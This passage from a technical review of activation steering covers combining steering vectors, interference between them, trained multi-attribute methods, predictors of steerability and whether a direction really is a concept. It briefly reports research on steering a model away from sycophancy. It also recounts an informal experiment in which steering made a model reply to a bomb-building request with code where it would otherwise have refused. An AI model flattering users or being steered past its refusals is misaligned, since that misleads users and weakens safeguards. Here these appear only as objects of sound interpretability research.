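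Every rule, including orthogonalising the vectors and using different layers, weakened the styles by at least 15 points, and only the unit-norm rule kept the text coherent. The first three rules overlap, though, because orthogonalising and the tuned mean both fall back to using different layers when the two styles have different tuned layers.

The tuning may explain some of the incoherence. It maximized the expression each vector produced on its own while keeping coherence above a minimum, so many vectors probably already brought coherence close to that minimum. Adding a second vector usually moves the activation further from its unsteered value.

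The researchers then combined one to four vectors on more realistic tasks, writing emails and summaries. The styles became weaker under every rule as they added vectors, and with four vectors, most rules produced text that showed none of the intended styles or even showed the opposite ones. Only the unit-norm rule kept the text coherent. The best balance came from the unit-norm rule at layer 20 in Qwen and from the tuned mean in Llama.

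The unit-norm rule makes some of this decline inevitable. With four vectors, each receives a quarter of the shared strength, and if they are perpendicular, their average is half as long as a single vector. Less steering should weaken expression and improve coherence, even if the effects add perfectly. Subbiah and colleagues found that coherence rose under this rule as they added vectors, and they suggest raising the shared strength to compensate. The decline under the different-layers rule is harder to explain this way, because each vector kept its full strength. Some of the vectors also worked poorly on these tasks by themselves, so combining them isn't the only cause of the low scores.

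### How vectors cancel and reinforce each other

Ghasemi and colleagues measured the lengths of steering vectors that people might want to combine, and the angles between them. At layer 14 of Llama 3.2 3B, the cosine similarity was −0.45 between the vectors for a concise tone and an expert tone, and 0.46 between those for a casual tone and an empathetic tone. In a separate set of vectors for personality traits, the longest was 2.8 times as long as the shortest at layer 7, but 1.4 times as long at layer 14.

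The effect of the angles is easy to calculate. Let a and b be vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity c. Their sum has a length of √(2 + 2c), and its component along either vector is 1 + c. The last two columns of the table show what happens if we first remove b's component along a, as in the orthogonalised rule:

| Cosine similarity | Length of a + b | Component along a or b | Along a, after orthogonalising b | Along b, after orthogonalising b |
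|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.45 | 1.05 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0 | 1.41 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.46 | 1.71 | 1.46 | 1 | 1.25 |

Adding the concise and expert vectors at equal length pushes only 55% as far along each direction as that vector would alone. Adding the casual and empathetic vectors pushes 46% further along each than that vector would alone. Orthogonalising the second vector against the first restores the full push along the first. For concise and expert, however, it reduces the push along the expert direction from 55% to 35%, because it removes the part of the expert vector that opposed the concise vector, while the concise vector still pushes against the expert direction.

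Changing the strengths works better. If both vectors are multiplied by 1/(1 + c), their sum has a component of exactly 1 along each. For the concise and expert vectors, both strengths become 1.82, and the length of the sum rises from 1.05 to 1.91. This corrects the cancellation in principle, but it also moves the activation further from its normal range.

Unequal lengths make the problem worse because the sum points mostly along the longer vector. If two perpendicular vectors have lengths of 2.8 and 1, their sum has a cosine similarity of 0.94 with the longer one and 0.34 with the shorter. If their cosine similarity were −0.45, the sum's component along the shorter vector would be 1 − 0.45 · 2.8 = −0.26, so adding both would push away from the shorter vector's intended trait. This last case is hypothetical, since the lengths and the cosine similarity were measured on different sets of vectors,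 but it shows how addition could reverse an effect, as happened with immigration in the experiment by van der Weij and colleagues.

### Side effects that add

Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, tried to make Llama 2 7B Chat warm without being sycophantic, as one might want from a model that acts as a therapist. They subtracted a sycophancy vector, added a warmth vector, and did both together. The last row of this table adds the two separate changes to the unsteered scores, which are percentages:

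| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| More warmth | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Both | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, if the effects add exactly | 45.5 | 31.0 |

The combination left the model much less warm, and the researchers describe the vectors as interfering with each other. Subtracting sycophancy lowered warmth by 35 points and adding the warmth vector raised it by only 4.5, so the combination was bound to reduce warmth. The combined change in warmth was within one point of the sum of these two effects. For sycophancy the gap was larger, at 6 points, but sycophancy still fell substantially. Here the span argument fails mainly because of side effects, and the assumption that effects add holds fairly well.

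To separate the traits, Ogasawara and colleagues write the part of an activation that lies in the span of the steering vectors as

z₁u₁ + z₂u₂

where u₁ and u₂ are the two vectors scaled to length 1. They change z₁ or z₂ and convert the result back. Two versions of this method raised warmth to 42% and 43%, with sycophancy still at 51.5%. Both warmth scores remain well below the unsteered 61.5%.

The new coordinates can't explain the whole improvement. Increasing z₂ by δ and converting back adds δu₂ to the activation, exactly as ordinary steering does. The gain from the version that adds a fixed amount, which scored 42%, must therefore come from different steering strengths or some other detail of the procedure. The version that scored 43% does differ from ordinary steering, because it sets each coordinate to a target value and so adds an amount that depends on the activation.

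### Three concepts in two dimensions

Researchers can't always avoid overlap by choosing better vectors. In a plane, for example, any third direction must overlap with at least one of two perpendicular directions. If the axes are chosen so that those two are (1, 0) and (0, 1), a vector (x, y) is perpendicular to both only if x = 0 and y = 0, and the zero vector has no direction.

The three evenly spaced arrows from the superposition example have these coordinates:

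(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87), (−0.5, −0.87)

Three steering vectors can add up to zero, in which case adding all three at equal strength does nothing. If the model measures each concept by the dot product of the activation with that concept's direction, the three measurements also add up to zero for every activation, so no choice of strengths can raise all three at once. Other arrangements of three directions in a plane have the same kind of limit, because the third measurement is always a weighted sum of the other two.

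A model can still store more concepts than it has dimensions if only a few are active at a time. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, calculate how many dimensions this requires. They write an activation as

z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m

where each of the m features has a value zᵢ between −1 and 1 and a representation vector aᵢ, and at most k of the values are not zero. A linear probe bᵢ has to recover every zᵢ to within an error ε. They prove that, for a fixed ε, a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough, and that nearly as many are necessary. Squaring the number of stored features only doubles this requirement, but doubling the number active at once quadruples it. A non-linear method of recovery would need only about k log(m/k) dimensions.

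The k² comes from interference. Every other active feature j adds zⱼ(bᵢ · aⱼ) to the output of the probe for feature i. If each of these dot products is at most μ in magnitude, the total error is at most about kμ. To keep the error below ε, μ must be below ε/k, and the number of dimensions needed for that grows as 1/μ², or k²/ε².

By this argument, a space of 4,096 dimensions has room for 100,000 directions whose pairwise cosine similarities are all below 0.11 in absolute value. If ten features are active at their full value of 1, their combined interference along another direction could reach 1.1, which is more than the value of any single feature. This happens only if the overlaps are all close to 0.11 and have matching signs. For random directions, most of the interference cancels, and the typical error is only about √(10/4096), or 0.05. A steering vector adds interference in proportion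 to its strength, so near-orthogonality offers less protection when steering is strong.

The dot products in this argument are between one feature's representation vector and another feature's probe. Two representation vectors can overlap heavily without any interference. For example:

| Feature | Representation vector | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Happy | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

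The representation vectors for cat, (1, 0), and happy, (1, 1), have a cosine similarity of 0.71. Yet the activation 2 · (1, 0) + 3 · (1, 1) = (5, 3) gives readings of 2 for cat and 3 for happy, which match the coefficients exactly. Garg and colleagues prove that the representation vectors of different features can be almost parallel, but only if the vectors or their probes are long. If all the vectors and probes have lengths near 1, different features must have nearly orthogonal representation vectors.

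Perpendicular steering vectors can also have side effects. If the first feature has a steering vector of (1, 0) and a probe of (1, 0.5), adding a second steering vector of (0, 1) raises the probe's reading by 0.5, even though the two steering vectors are perpendicular. You therefore can't predict from cosine similarity alone whether two steering vectors will combine well.

### Interactions in later layers

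Even without these side effects, perpendicular vectors can interact in later layers. Suppose an activation starts at (0, 0), and a unit in the next layer computes max(0, x + y − 1). Adding (1, 0) or (0, 1) alone leaves the unit's output at 0, but adding both raises it to 1.

Normalisation causes a more general interaction. Adding (3, 0, 0) to the activation (0, 0, 4) gives a vector of length 5, and its first entry is 0.60 of that length. If we also add the perpendicular vector (0, 3, 0), the length grows to 5.83 and the first entry's share falls to 0.51. Because the next layer normalises its input, the second vector weakens the effect of the first. In a space with more dimensions, adding four such perpendicular vectors in total would reduce each one's share to 0.42. Adding more vectors is therefore likely to weaken the expression of each one somewhat, however well researchers separate the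 directions.

Two steering vectors can still interfere when they are added at different layers. The second vector lengthens an activation that already contains the first, and later layers process both. If every layer were affine, the vectors' effects would add exactly, whether they were added at the same layer or at different ones.

### Trained methods

Training can adjust both the vectors and the occasions on which they act. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, propose MAT-STEER, which replaces an activation h with

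h + G₁(h)θ₁ + … + G_T(h)θ_T

θₜ is the learned vector for attribute t, and Gₜ(h) is a learned gate between 0 and 1 that sets the vector's strength for each token. Training moves the activations for undesirable answers towards those for desirable ones. It also penalises gates that open when the activation already looks desirable, and favours opening few gates at once. A penalty on squared cosine similarities pushes the vectors towards being orthogonal, but allows some overlap where it helps. Finally, the method rescales the steered activation to its original length.

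On question-answering tests of truthfulness, toxicity and bias, MAT-STEER improved average accuracy by 3% over existing methods. In open-ended writing, judged on qualities such as helpfulness and coherence, it won 55.82% of comparisons against the best competing method that steers activations. MAT-STEER's gates make the intervention depend on the input, so these results can't show that fixed vectors add once they are orthogonal.

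Ghasemi and colleagues compared MAT-STEER with their own untrained method, ORBIT, which finds the span of all the attributes' directions and rotates the activation within it towards a combined target. They also tested K-Steering, which trains a small classifier to recognise the attributes and follows its gradients. The table shows how much each method changed the scores for combinations of personality traits in Llama 3.1 8B. Without steering, the average trait score was 1.42 out of 10 for two traits and 1.71 for three, and coherence was about 98 out of 100:

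| Method | Trait score, two traits | Trait score, three traits | Coherence, two traits | Coherence, three traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORBIT | +1.66 | +1.75 | −3.1 | −6.4 |
| Plain addition | +0.62 | +0.29 | −5.6 | −5.1 |
| K-Steering | +0.16 | −0.04 | −5.6 | −5.9 |
| MAT-STEER | +0.09 | +0.07 | +0.1 | 0.0 |

Both trained methods changed the traits less than plain addition did, though MAT-STEER kept the text as coherent as before. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of rotating, because ORBIT also acts at every layer and skips tokens that already lean towards the target, while plain addition acts on every token at one layer.

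In another test, the researchers steered Llama 3 8B towards helpful, coherent and concise answers and scored each quality from 0 to 4. MAT-STEER lowered helpfulness from 3.47 to 3.23 and made the answers wordier. MSRS, another trained method, learns a shared subspace and a separate one for each attribute. It lowered helpfulness to 3.26 and left length almost unchanged. ORBIT kept helpfulness at 3.47 and made the answers shorter.

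These results conflict with the earlier success of MAT-STEER, and in each comparison the winning method was developed by the team that ran it. The tasks also differed, and a trained method's performance may depend heavily on its examples and settings. Trained methods also require retraining to add or replace an attribute, while computing a new difference of means requires only new examples.

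## Why does one vector work on some inputs and fail on others?

If the log-odds of an answer were an affine function of the activation, a steering vector would have the same effect on every input. Write f for the log-odds and g for its slopes, which are the same everywhere if f is affine. Then

f(h + αv) − f(h) = α(g · v)

and the right-hand side doesn't contain h. In real models the effect varies widely between inputs and sometimes has the wrong sign. Researchers can predict fairly well which behaviours respond to steering, and at which layers, but not which inputs do.

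### The spread across inputs

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to measure this spread. They applied contrastive activation addition to Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat on 40 multiple-choice datasets, most of them about a single trait or opinion. For each question, they measured the log-odds of the answer that matches the behaviour over the other answer at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. They then fitted a line to these values and used its slope as the steerability score. With a slope of 2, each unit of strength raises the log-odds by 2, which multiplies the odds by about 7.4. With a negative slope, increasing the strength makes the matching answer less likely.

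The slopes varied widely within every dataset. In datasets where steering worked well, most slopes clustered around a single positive value. They often formed two clusters where it worked poorly, and in several datasets steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the questions.

The answer format explained much of the variation in some datasets, but in others most of it remained unexplained. Some vectors worked much better when the matching answer was "A", and others when it was "B". This happened even though the researchers had balanced the examples so that the matching answer was "A" as often as "B" and, in the yes-or-no datasets, "Yes" as often as "No".

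### Multiple choice needs a non-linear response

Steering would fail on such questions if the log-odds of "A" over "B" were an affine function of the steered activation. Adding v would then change the log-odds by the same amount, say 2, on every question. This would make the behaviour more likely on the half of the questions where "A" matches it and less likely on the half where "B" does, so the average effect would be zero.

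A vector for a behaviour can therefore work on both kinds of question only if the later layers combine it with information about which letter stands for which option. The same kind of combination turns "mine" and "yours" into black and white in Othello. The behaviour may still have a linear representation, because only the step from the representation to the letters has to be non-linear.

If the model combines the two imperfectly, the result looks like the weaker datasets. Suppose a vector raises the log-odds of the matching answer by 1 and also favours "A" by 2. The log-odds of the matching answer then rise by 3 when it is "A" and fall by 1 when it is "B". If each letter matches in half of the questions, the average effect is 1, which looks like modest success even though half of the questions moved the wrong way.

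### Other prompts, models and methods

Tan and colleagues also tested their vectors on prompts with added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. They point out that success on the original kind of prompt is evidence only of local linearity, since any smooth function is nearly linear over a small enough range, and that success on different prompts requires more than this. Steerability on the original and altered prompts had a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen, although the effects were weaker on average on the altered prompts. Vectors transferred somewhat better between prompts on which the unsteered model already behaved similarly. This is a practical limitation because people usually steer a model towards something it would not otherwise do.

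Datasets that were easier to steer in Llama also tended to be easier to steer in Qwen (rank correlation 0.77), and the researchers conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. But each dataset covered a different behaviour, so the correlation can't separate the effect of the behaviour from that of the examples' quality and wording. Braun partly separated these effects by building vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions, but they worked about equally well overall and tended to succeed on the same datasets. The prompt format therefore seems to matter less than the behaviour or the underlying questions.

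Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, found much larger differences between models. They tested three methods, only one of which adds a vector:

- **Function vectors:** add up the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts with worked examples, then add the result to the activation for a prompt without examples.
- **Task vectors:** replace the activation with one from a prompt that contains examples.
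- **DoLa:** compare the predictions of the last layer with those of an earlier one, without changing any activation.

DoLa clearly helped Llama 1 and, on one of two tests, Pythia, but brought little or no benefit in the rest of the ten models tested. For the other two methods, the researchers used up to 36 models and 11 tasks, such as naming antonyms or capitals and translating words. The table gives the share of model–task combinations in which each method recovered more than a given fraction of the accuracy that the model reached with five examples in its prompt:

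| Method | Over 50% | Over 75% | Over 90% | Over 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

These figures are best cases, because the researchers kept the highest score across all layers and, in the second row, also across strengths from 0.5 to 64 and head counts from 2 to 1,024. The best strength varied between models. Differences in architecture, such as the number of layers or heads, did not explain which models failed.

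This may not contradict the finding that steerability depends mostly on the dataset, because the two studies measured different things. Tan and colleagues measured how far log-odds moved in two chat models, while Da Silva and colleagues tested whether a vector could make each of 36 models perform a task. Steerability may also happen to be similar in two models but vary across a larger set.

### Agreement and separation

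Braun looked in the activations used to build a vector for signs that it would be unreliable. He used Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 datasets of the same kind, building each vector from 250 pairs of activations at layer 13 and testing it on 500 other questions. He measured reliability by the share of questions on which applying the vector at a strength of 1 lowered the log-odds of the matching answer.

Two properties of the training activations predicted the results. Directional agreement is the average cosine similarity between the individual differences and the steering vector. Separation is the distance between the two groups along the steering direction, relative to their spread:

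d′ = |mean(P⁺) − mean(P⁻)| / √(½(var(P⁺) + var(P⁻)))

Here P⁺ and P⁻ are the positions along that direction of the examples with and without the behaviour. We can calculate both the agreement and d′ for the six activations used earlier to build v = (3, 1). Their three differences have cosine similarities with v of 0.8, 0.89 and 1, so the agreement is 0.90. The activations' dot products with v, used earlier as probe scores, have a mean of 17 and a variance of 8.67 with the concept, and a mean of 7 and a variance of 4.67 without it, so d′ = 10/√6.67, or about 3.9.

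Higher agreement and better separation were each associated with larger and more reliable effects. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. Curved features would produce low agreement, but so would examples that differ in many irrelevant ways.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the comparison to six newer models and 38 datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety. They added a signal-to-noise ratio,

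S = ‖v‖² / (total variance with the behaviour + total variance without it)

where ‖v‖ is the length of v and the total variance is the sum of the variances of all the entries. In the small example, S is 10/(1.33 + 1.33) = 3.75. Unlike d′, S counts spread in every direction, including directions perpendicular to v.

The table gives correlations with steerability across all combinations of dataset and layer. The ordinary correlation, unlike the rank correlation, measures how close the relationship is to a straight line.

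| Model | S, ordinary | Agreement, ordinary | S, rank | Agreement, rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.73 |

Bhattarai and Alhanai call S the best predictor, but agreement has the higher rank correlation in all six models. The two are close to being the same measure. If T is the total variance of the differences, a typical difference has a length of about √(‖v‖² + T), of which ‖v‖ lies along v. The agreement is therefore about ‖v‖/√(‖v‖² + T). If the two activations in a pair vary independently, T is the denominator of S, and

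agreement ≈ √(S / (1 + S))

For S = 3.75, the formula gives 0.89, compared with the 0.90 found above. The formula always rises with S, so the two measures should rank datasets almost identically. Their ordinary correlations differ mainly because the relationship is curved.

Part of the correlation may come from the length of v. Steerability is the effect per unit of strength, so doubling the length of v roughly doubles steerability, and it also quadruples the numerator of S. But length is not the whole explanation, because on the persona datasets S predicted steerability better than its numerator alone did in all but one model. There was also still a correlation of 0.74 after removing differences between datasets, and the same after removing differences between layers instead.

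To find out what S measures, they generated artificial activations from a known feature direction plus overlapping distractors. S had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the difference of means matched the true direction, −0.33 with the number of active distractors, and almost none with how much the directions overlapped. So S seems to measure whether the examples were good enough to recover the direction. But the artificial feature was linear by design, so this test doesn't show whether a low S in a real model comes from noisy examples or from a concept that has no single direction.

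### Linear accessibility

Billa predicts success from the model's output instead of the spread of the examples. Billa applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to the activation at some layer, as if it were the last layer, and checks whether the most likely token is the correct answer, such as "France" for "Paris is the capital of". The concept's linear accessibility at that layer is the share of prompts for which the token is correct.

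When Billa compared concepts that differed in their number of possible answers and in the form of their prompts, accessibility barely predicted steering, with a rank correlation of 0.18. He therefore built 25 more uniform families, each with two possible answers, such as Europe or Asia, and about the same number of prompts for each answer. Steering results were available for up to 24 of them. The table gives the rank correlation between a family's highest accessibility at any layer and the largest increase in the target word's probability:

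| Model | All families | Only families with accessibility above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.91 | 0.84 |

Many families had almost no accessibility and almost no steering effect, which raises the correlations computed across all families. Without those families, accessibility still ranks concepts well in three models but only moderately in Pythia and Gemma, and these last figures rest on between 9 and 14 families each. Accessibility also clearly misranked some concepts. In Gemma, it was higher for plant-or-animal (0.49) than for Europe-or-Asia (0.41), but steering raised the target's probability by only 4 percentage points for plant-or-animal, compared with 20 for Europe-or-Asia.

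Accessibility was also useful for choosing which layer to steer. For arithmetic, geography and sequences such as the days of the week, its rank correlation with the steering effect across layers was between 0.66 and 0.93 in four models. Some of this correlation arises because both quantities rise towards the end of a network. In Gemma, the correlation over five families was 0.51 after controlling for depth.

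In all four models, accessibility was zero for roughly the first 70% to 80% of the layers. Adding a London-to-Paris vector at layer 13 of Gemma's 26 layers changed nothing, but adding it at layer 22 made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". Many other studies found that steering worked best in the middle layers, and a difference in tasks may explain why. Billa steers towards one word, whereas a trait such as sycophancy can affect many words and may depend on processing in later layers. His test on refusal fits this explanation, since steering worked from the middle of the network onwards. Refusal has no single correct token, so in that test he measured how well the refusal direction separated harmful from harmless requests, rather than accessibility.

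Results disagree on whether separation predicts steering success because they use different measures of separation. Billa trained probes that identified the target answer with over 93% accuracy at every layer of Gemma, yet steering in the early layers had no effect. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a trained probe can nearly always find some direction that separates two groups of a few hundred examples, so probe accuracy is high at every layer and predicts little about steering. S and d′ describe the difference of means itself and have no such ceiling, so they can still distinguish cases where steering works from cases where it fails.

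Billa examined individual prompts on which steering failed, in three of his families. In 30% to 90% of the failures, depending on the family, the activation already pointed away from the steering direction before the vector was added. But another 10% to 35% looked just like successes on all five properties he measured.

### The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, argue that such failures are unavoidable. Their explanation has five steps:

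1. **Axis.** For one input, subtract its activation from that of a fluent output expressing the target concept. This difference, v_d, is the ideal steering vector for that input.
2. **Contributions.** Assume that v_d is a sum of contributions from several concepts, each with a fixed direction. The directions may overlap, as they must when there are more concepts than dimensions.
3. **Cancellation.** Split each contribution into a part along the axis and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular parts add up to zero.
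4. **Normal plane.** Take the plane spanned by the target concept's perpendicular part and the main direction among the other concepts' perpendicular parts.
5. **Sectors.** A real steering vector deviates from the axis, and its deviation has a direction within the plane, called its phase. In "sensitive" sectors the target concept outweighs the others and appears easily. Elsewhere it appears late or not at all.

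For example, suppose v_d = (4, 0, 0) is the sum of a contribution of (3, 2, 0) from the target concept and contributions of (1, −2, 1) and (0, 0, −1) from two others. The parts perpendicular to v_d are (0, 2, 0), (0, −2, 1) and (0, 0, −1), which cancel. The steering vectors (3, 1, 0) and (3, −1, 0) have the same cosine similarity with the v_d axis, 0.95, but the perpendicular part of (3, 1, 0) points in the same direction as the target's, while that of (3, −1, 0) points in the opposite direction. On this account, the same vector can succeed on one input and fail on another because each input has its own axis and plane.

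The perpendicular parts of any vectors that add up to v_d cancel, whether or not the vectors stand for concepts, so the cancellation is not evidence for the hypothesis. It also makes the definition of the sectors ambiguous. Gao and colleagues write the deviation as a weighted sum of the perpendicular parts and call the phase sensitive if the target's weight exceeds the sum of the others. But because the parts cancel, adding the same number to every weight leaves the deviation unchanged. For example, the deviation (0, 1, 0) is 0.5 times the target's part, with weights of 0 for the other two, which makes the phase sensitive. Adding 1 to every weight gives the same deviation with weights of 1.5, 1 and 1. The target's weight is now less than the sum of the others, so the phase no longer counts as sensitive.

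Their proof that sectors are unpredictable uses dot products with the deviation instead, which are unique. The cancellation then makes the other concepts' combined contribution the negative of the target's, so the sensitive sector is the half of the plane on the same side as the target's part. But the proof depends on cases where the others' combined contribution can be larger or smaller in size than the target's, which the cancellation rules out.

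Someone who knows only v and v_d still can't tell which way the target's part points, since contributions of (3, 2, 0) and (3, −2, 0) are both compatible with v_d = (4, 0, 0). But the hypothesis gives each concept a fixed direction, and anyone who knew that direction could work out the sector. The size of the deviation, which Gao and colleagues say can be predicted, follows directly from v and v_d. Even this prediction requires v_d, which they get by instructing the model to express the concept and recording the activation.

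Fixed directions don't explain why a steering vector works on some inputs and fails on others. If a concept's strength were the dot product of the activation with (3, 2, 0), adding (3, 1, 0) would raise it by 9 + 2 = 11 on every input. Choosing a different axis would change how much of the 11 comes from the axis and how much from the plane perpendicular to it, but not the total. This split matters only if the model responds differently to the two parts, and that non-linear response is an extra assumption.

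The experiments covered 100 concepts from text, code and mathematics in Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B Chat, with a further check on Qwen 2.5 14B. For each input, the researchers optimised steering vectors of 20 different lengths. They took the main direction among these vectors as the cylinder's axis and the next two as the plane. These three directions accounted for 95% of the variance in Gemma. A dominant axis is unsurprising, though, because every search started from a multiple of v_d, so the vectors lay along one line before the optimisation began.

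They then measured the loss at many points on each cylinder, where a lower loss means the model is more likely to write the target text. The average loss varied by 6.05 along the axis but by only 0.51 between phases. With random directions in place of all three, the figures were 1.59 and 0.07. Phase therefore affects the loss, but much less than distance along the axis does. A control that kept the axis and randomised only the plane would have tested the sectors more directly.

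In another test, they gradually removed the part of each steering vector perpendicular to v_d. The concept then appeared only at higher strengths, and the text stayed coherent up to higher strengths. The hypothesis predicts both changes, but removing part of a vector also shortens it, which would cause both changes anyway.

One part of the hypothesis conflicts with the results on S. Gao and colleagues expect agreement to predict steering better than separation does, because separation ignores the perpendicular parts. This is true of d′, but S includes spread in perpendicular directions, which is why it predicts steering as well as agreement does.

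Their most direct evidence about individual inputs is a negative result. If the difference vector v_d determined how an input responds, inputs with similar v_d should start to show the concept at similar steering strengths. The correlation was −0.034 in Gemma and 0.019 in Qwen, neither distinguishable from zero. Gao (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering*, attributes this instability to geometry, not noise. But hidden sectors are only one possible reason for a correlation of zero. Two inputs with the same v_d can also start at different distances from the point where the concept dominates the text, so the nearer one will need less steering.

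## Does successful steering show that the direction is the concept?

Successful steering with a vector doesn't show that the model itself uses that vector to represent the concept. Many different vectors can have the same effect, and a vector can work through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use. The names of steering vectors can be misleading because researchers usually name a vector after its effect, so one that produces refusals becomes "the refusal vector".

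### Different vectors with the same effect

Suppose an activation has three entries, (x, y, z), and the logits of two words are x + z and y + z. Adding n = (1, 1, −1) changes neither logit, and the same goes for every multiple of n. These multiples form the null space of the readout, the subspace of vectors it ignores. For any linear readout J and any n in its null space,

J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv

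so v and v + n have identical effects at every strength. In the example, four very different vectors all raise the first logit by 2 and leave the second alone:

| Vector | Entries | Cosine similarity with v |
|---|---|---|
| v | (2, 0, 0) | 1 |
| v + n | (3, 1, −1) | 0.90 |
| v − 2n | (0, −2, 2) | 0 |
| v − 3n | (−1, −3, 3) | −0.23 |

No steering experiment on this readout can show which of them the model uses to represent the concept. Choosing the shortest vector with this effect, about (1.33, −0.67, 0.67), doesn't settle the question, because which vector is shortest depends on the coordinates. Recorded activations are more helpful. If activations on texts with the concept differ from those on other texts by (2, 0, 0), that favours v, but this evidence comes from the recordings rather than from steering.

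Venkatesh and Kurapath generalize this. They assume that a researcher can read and change the activations at one layer and observe the output, and that the logits respond linearly to small changes. If the Jacobian J has a nonzero null space, infinitely many vectors are then equivalent to any given v, because adding a vector n from the null space to v doesn't change the logits. But J may not have a nonzero null space, since a model has many more logits than activation entries. J also changes with the prompt, while the proof treats its null space as fixed. The vectors v and v + n are equivalent on every prompt only if n is in the null space for all of them.

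To estimate the size of the null space, Venkatesh and Kurapath counted the dimensions in which activations varied noticeably over 200 prompts. They found about 60 of 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B and between 116 and 139 of 2,048 in Qwen 2.5 3B. With one activation per prompt, however, 200 prompts can reveal at most 199 dimensions in any model. Adding a vector along a direction in which activations rarely vary may also have a strong effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify that the directions with little variation match the null space.

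In the main experiment, adding a random perpendicular vector to the steering vector v barely changed the trait classifiers' scores. Across five traits, Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation) averaged 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. Effects below 0.2 are usually considered negligible.

The logits were far from equivalent, though. Adding a perpendicular vector as long as v moved the logits 85% to 105% as far as v had in Qwen, and 54% to 84% as far in Llama. A vector in the null space would not have moved them at all. Venkatesh and Kurapath stress that replacing v with a random vector of the same length moved the logits further than adding the perpendicular vector did. But a replacement removes one vector and adds another, so the total change is about √2 times as long. If the model were equally sensitive to v and to random directions, the addition would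 move the logits 1/√2, or 0.71, times as far as the replacement, even without a null space. In Qwen, this ratio was between 0.67 and 0.73.

The experiment therefore supports a narrower claim than the proof does, namely that trait classifiers often can't distinguish two interventions that change the model's predictions in different ways. This is still a problem for anyone who uses classifier scores to identify a concept's direction.

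They also compared v with the direction in which the activations varied most. The two directions had cosine similarities from −0.54 to 0.32, yet steering with them produced similar scores (Cohen's d never exceeded about 0.25). Scores would also be similar if neither vector had much effect, so this comparison is informative only for traits where both vectors clearly worked better than no steering.

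### More than 800 vectors for writing code

Jacob G-W's informal experiment, *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* (2024), started with a vector that made Qwen 1.5 1.8B Chat reply in code. When asked how to build a bomb, the steered model wrote a Python class called "Bomb". G-W then used gradient descent to find a vector at layer 8 that was perpendicular to the first but had the same effect on the activations at layer 16. He repeated the search, keeping each new vector perpendicular to all the earlier ones. More than 800 of the vectors found this way made the model write code. After about the thousandth, most produced refusals or ordinary answers to the question.

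The new vectors needed a length of about 20, compared with 7 for the original. Several that Jacob G-W shortened to 7 had no effect. The average of the first 20 vectors also produced a refusal, although it lies in the span of vectors that each produce code. A commenter pointed out that averaging n perpendicular vectors of equal length divides the length by √n, so this average had a length of only about 4.5. When Jacob G-W multiplied the averages by √n, they produced code again.

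He and his commenters proposed several explanations:

- The model might store a common concept such as code in many places. Jacob G-W doubted that it would need 800.
- The vectors might push activations outside their normal range. Their length supports this, but he thought their success on other prompts counted against it.
- Each vector might stand for a single token that often appears in code.
- There might be one real direction for code, with which every vector overlaps slightly.
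- The layers in between might turn very different inputs into similar outputs.

The single-direction explanation predicts that the plain average of 20 of these vectors should work as well as any one of them. The squared cosine similarities between one direction and any set of mutually perpendicular vectors add up to at most 1. If 800 such vectors overlap equally with the code direction, each has a cosine similarity of at most 1/√800, or about 0.035, so a vector of length 20 pushes at most about 0.7 along that direction. Averaging 20 of them leaves the push unchanged. But the average produced a refusal, and the commenter who had proposed the explanation agreed that something non-linear must be happening.

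Another commenter measured the activations at layer 16 and found that different code vectors made them nearly parallel, while random vectors did not. This supports the last explanation, though the search had selected the code vectors for this same property. Jacob G-W tested his vectors by adding them, not by ablation, so his tests show that many inputs can trigger code, but they don't show that the model has hundreds of representations of it.

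### A direction that opens an unused route

Null directions are harmless in a steering vector but can be misleading in activation patching, which replaces part of an activation with the same part from another prompt. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show how in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, using a tiny network that copies its input. For input x, the network's hidden activation is (x, 0, x), and for an activation (a, b, c) its output is 2b + c.

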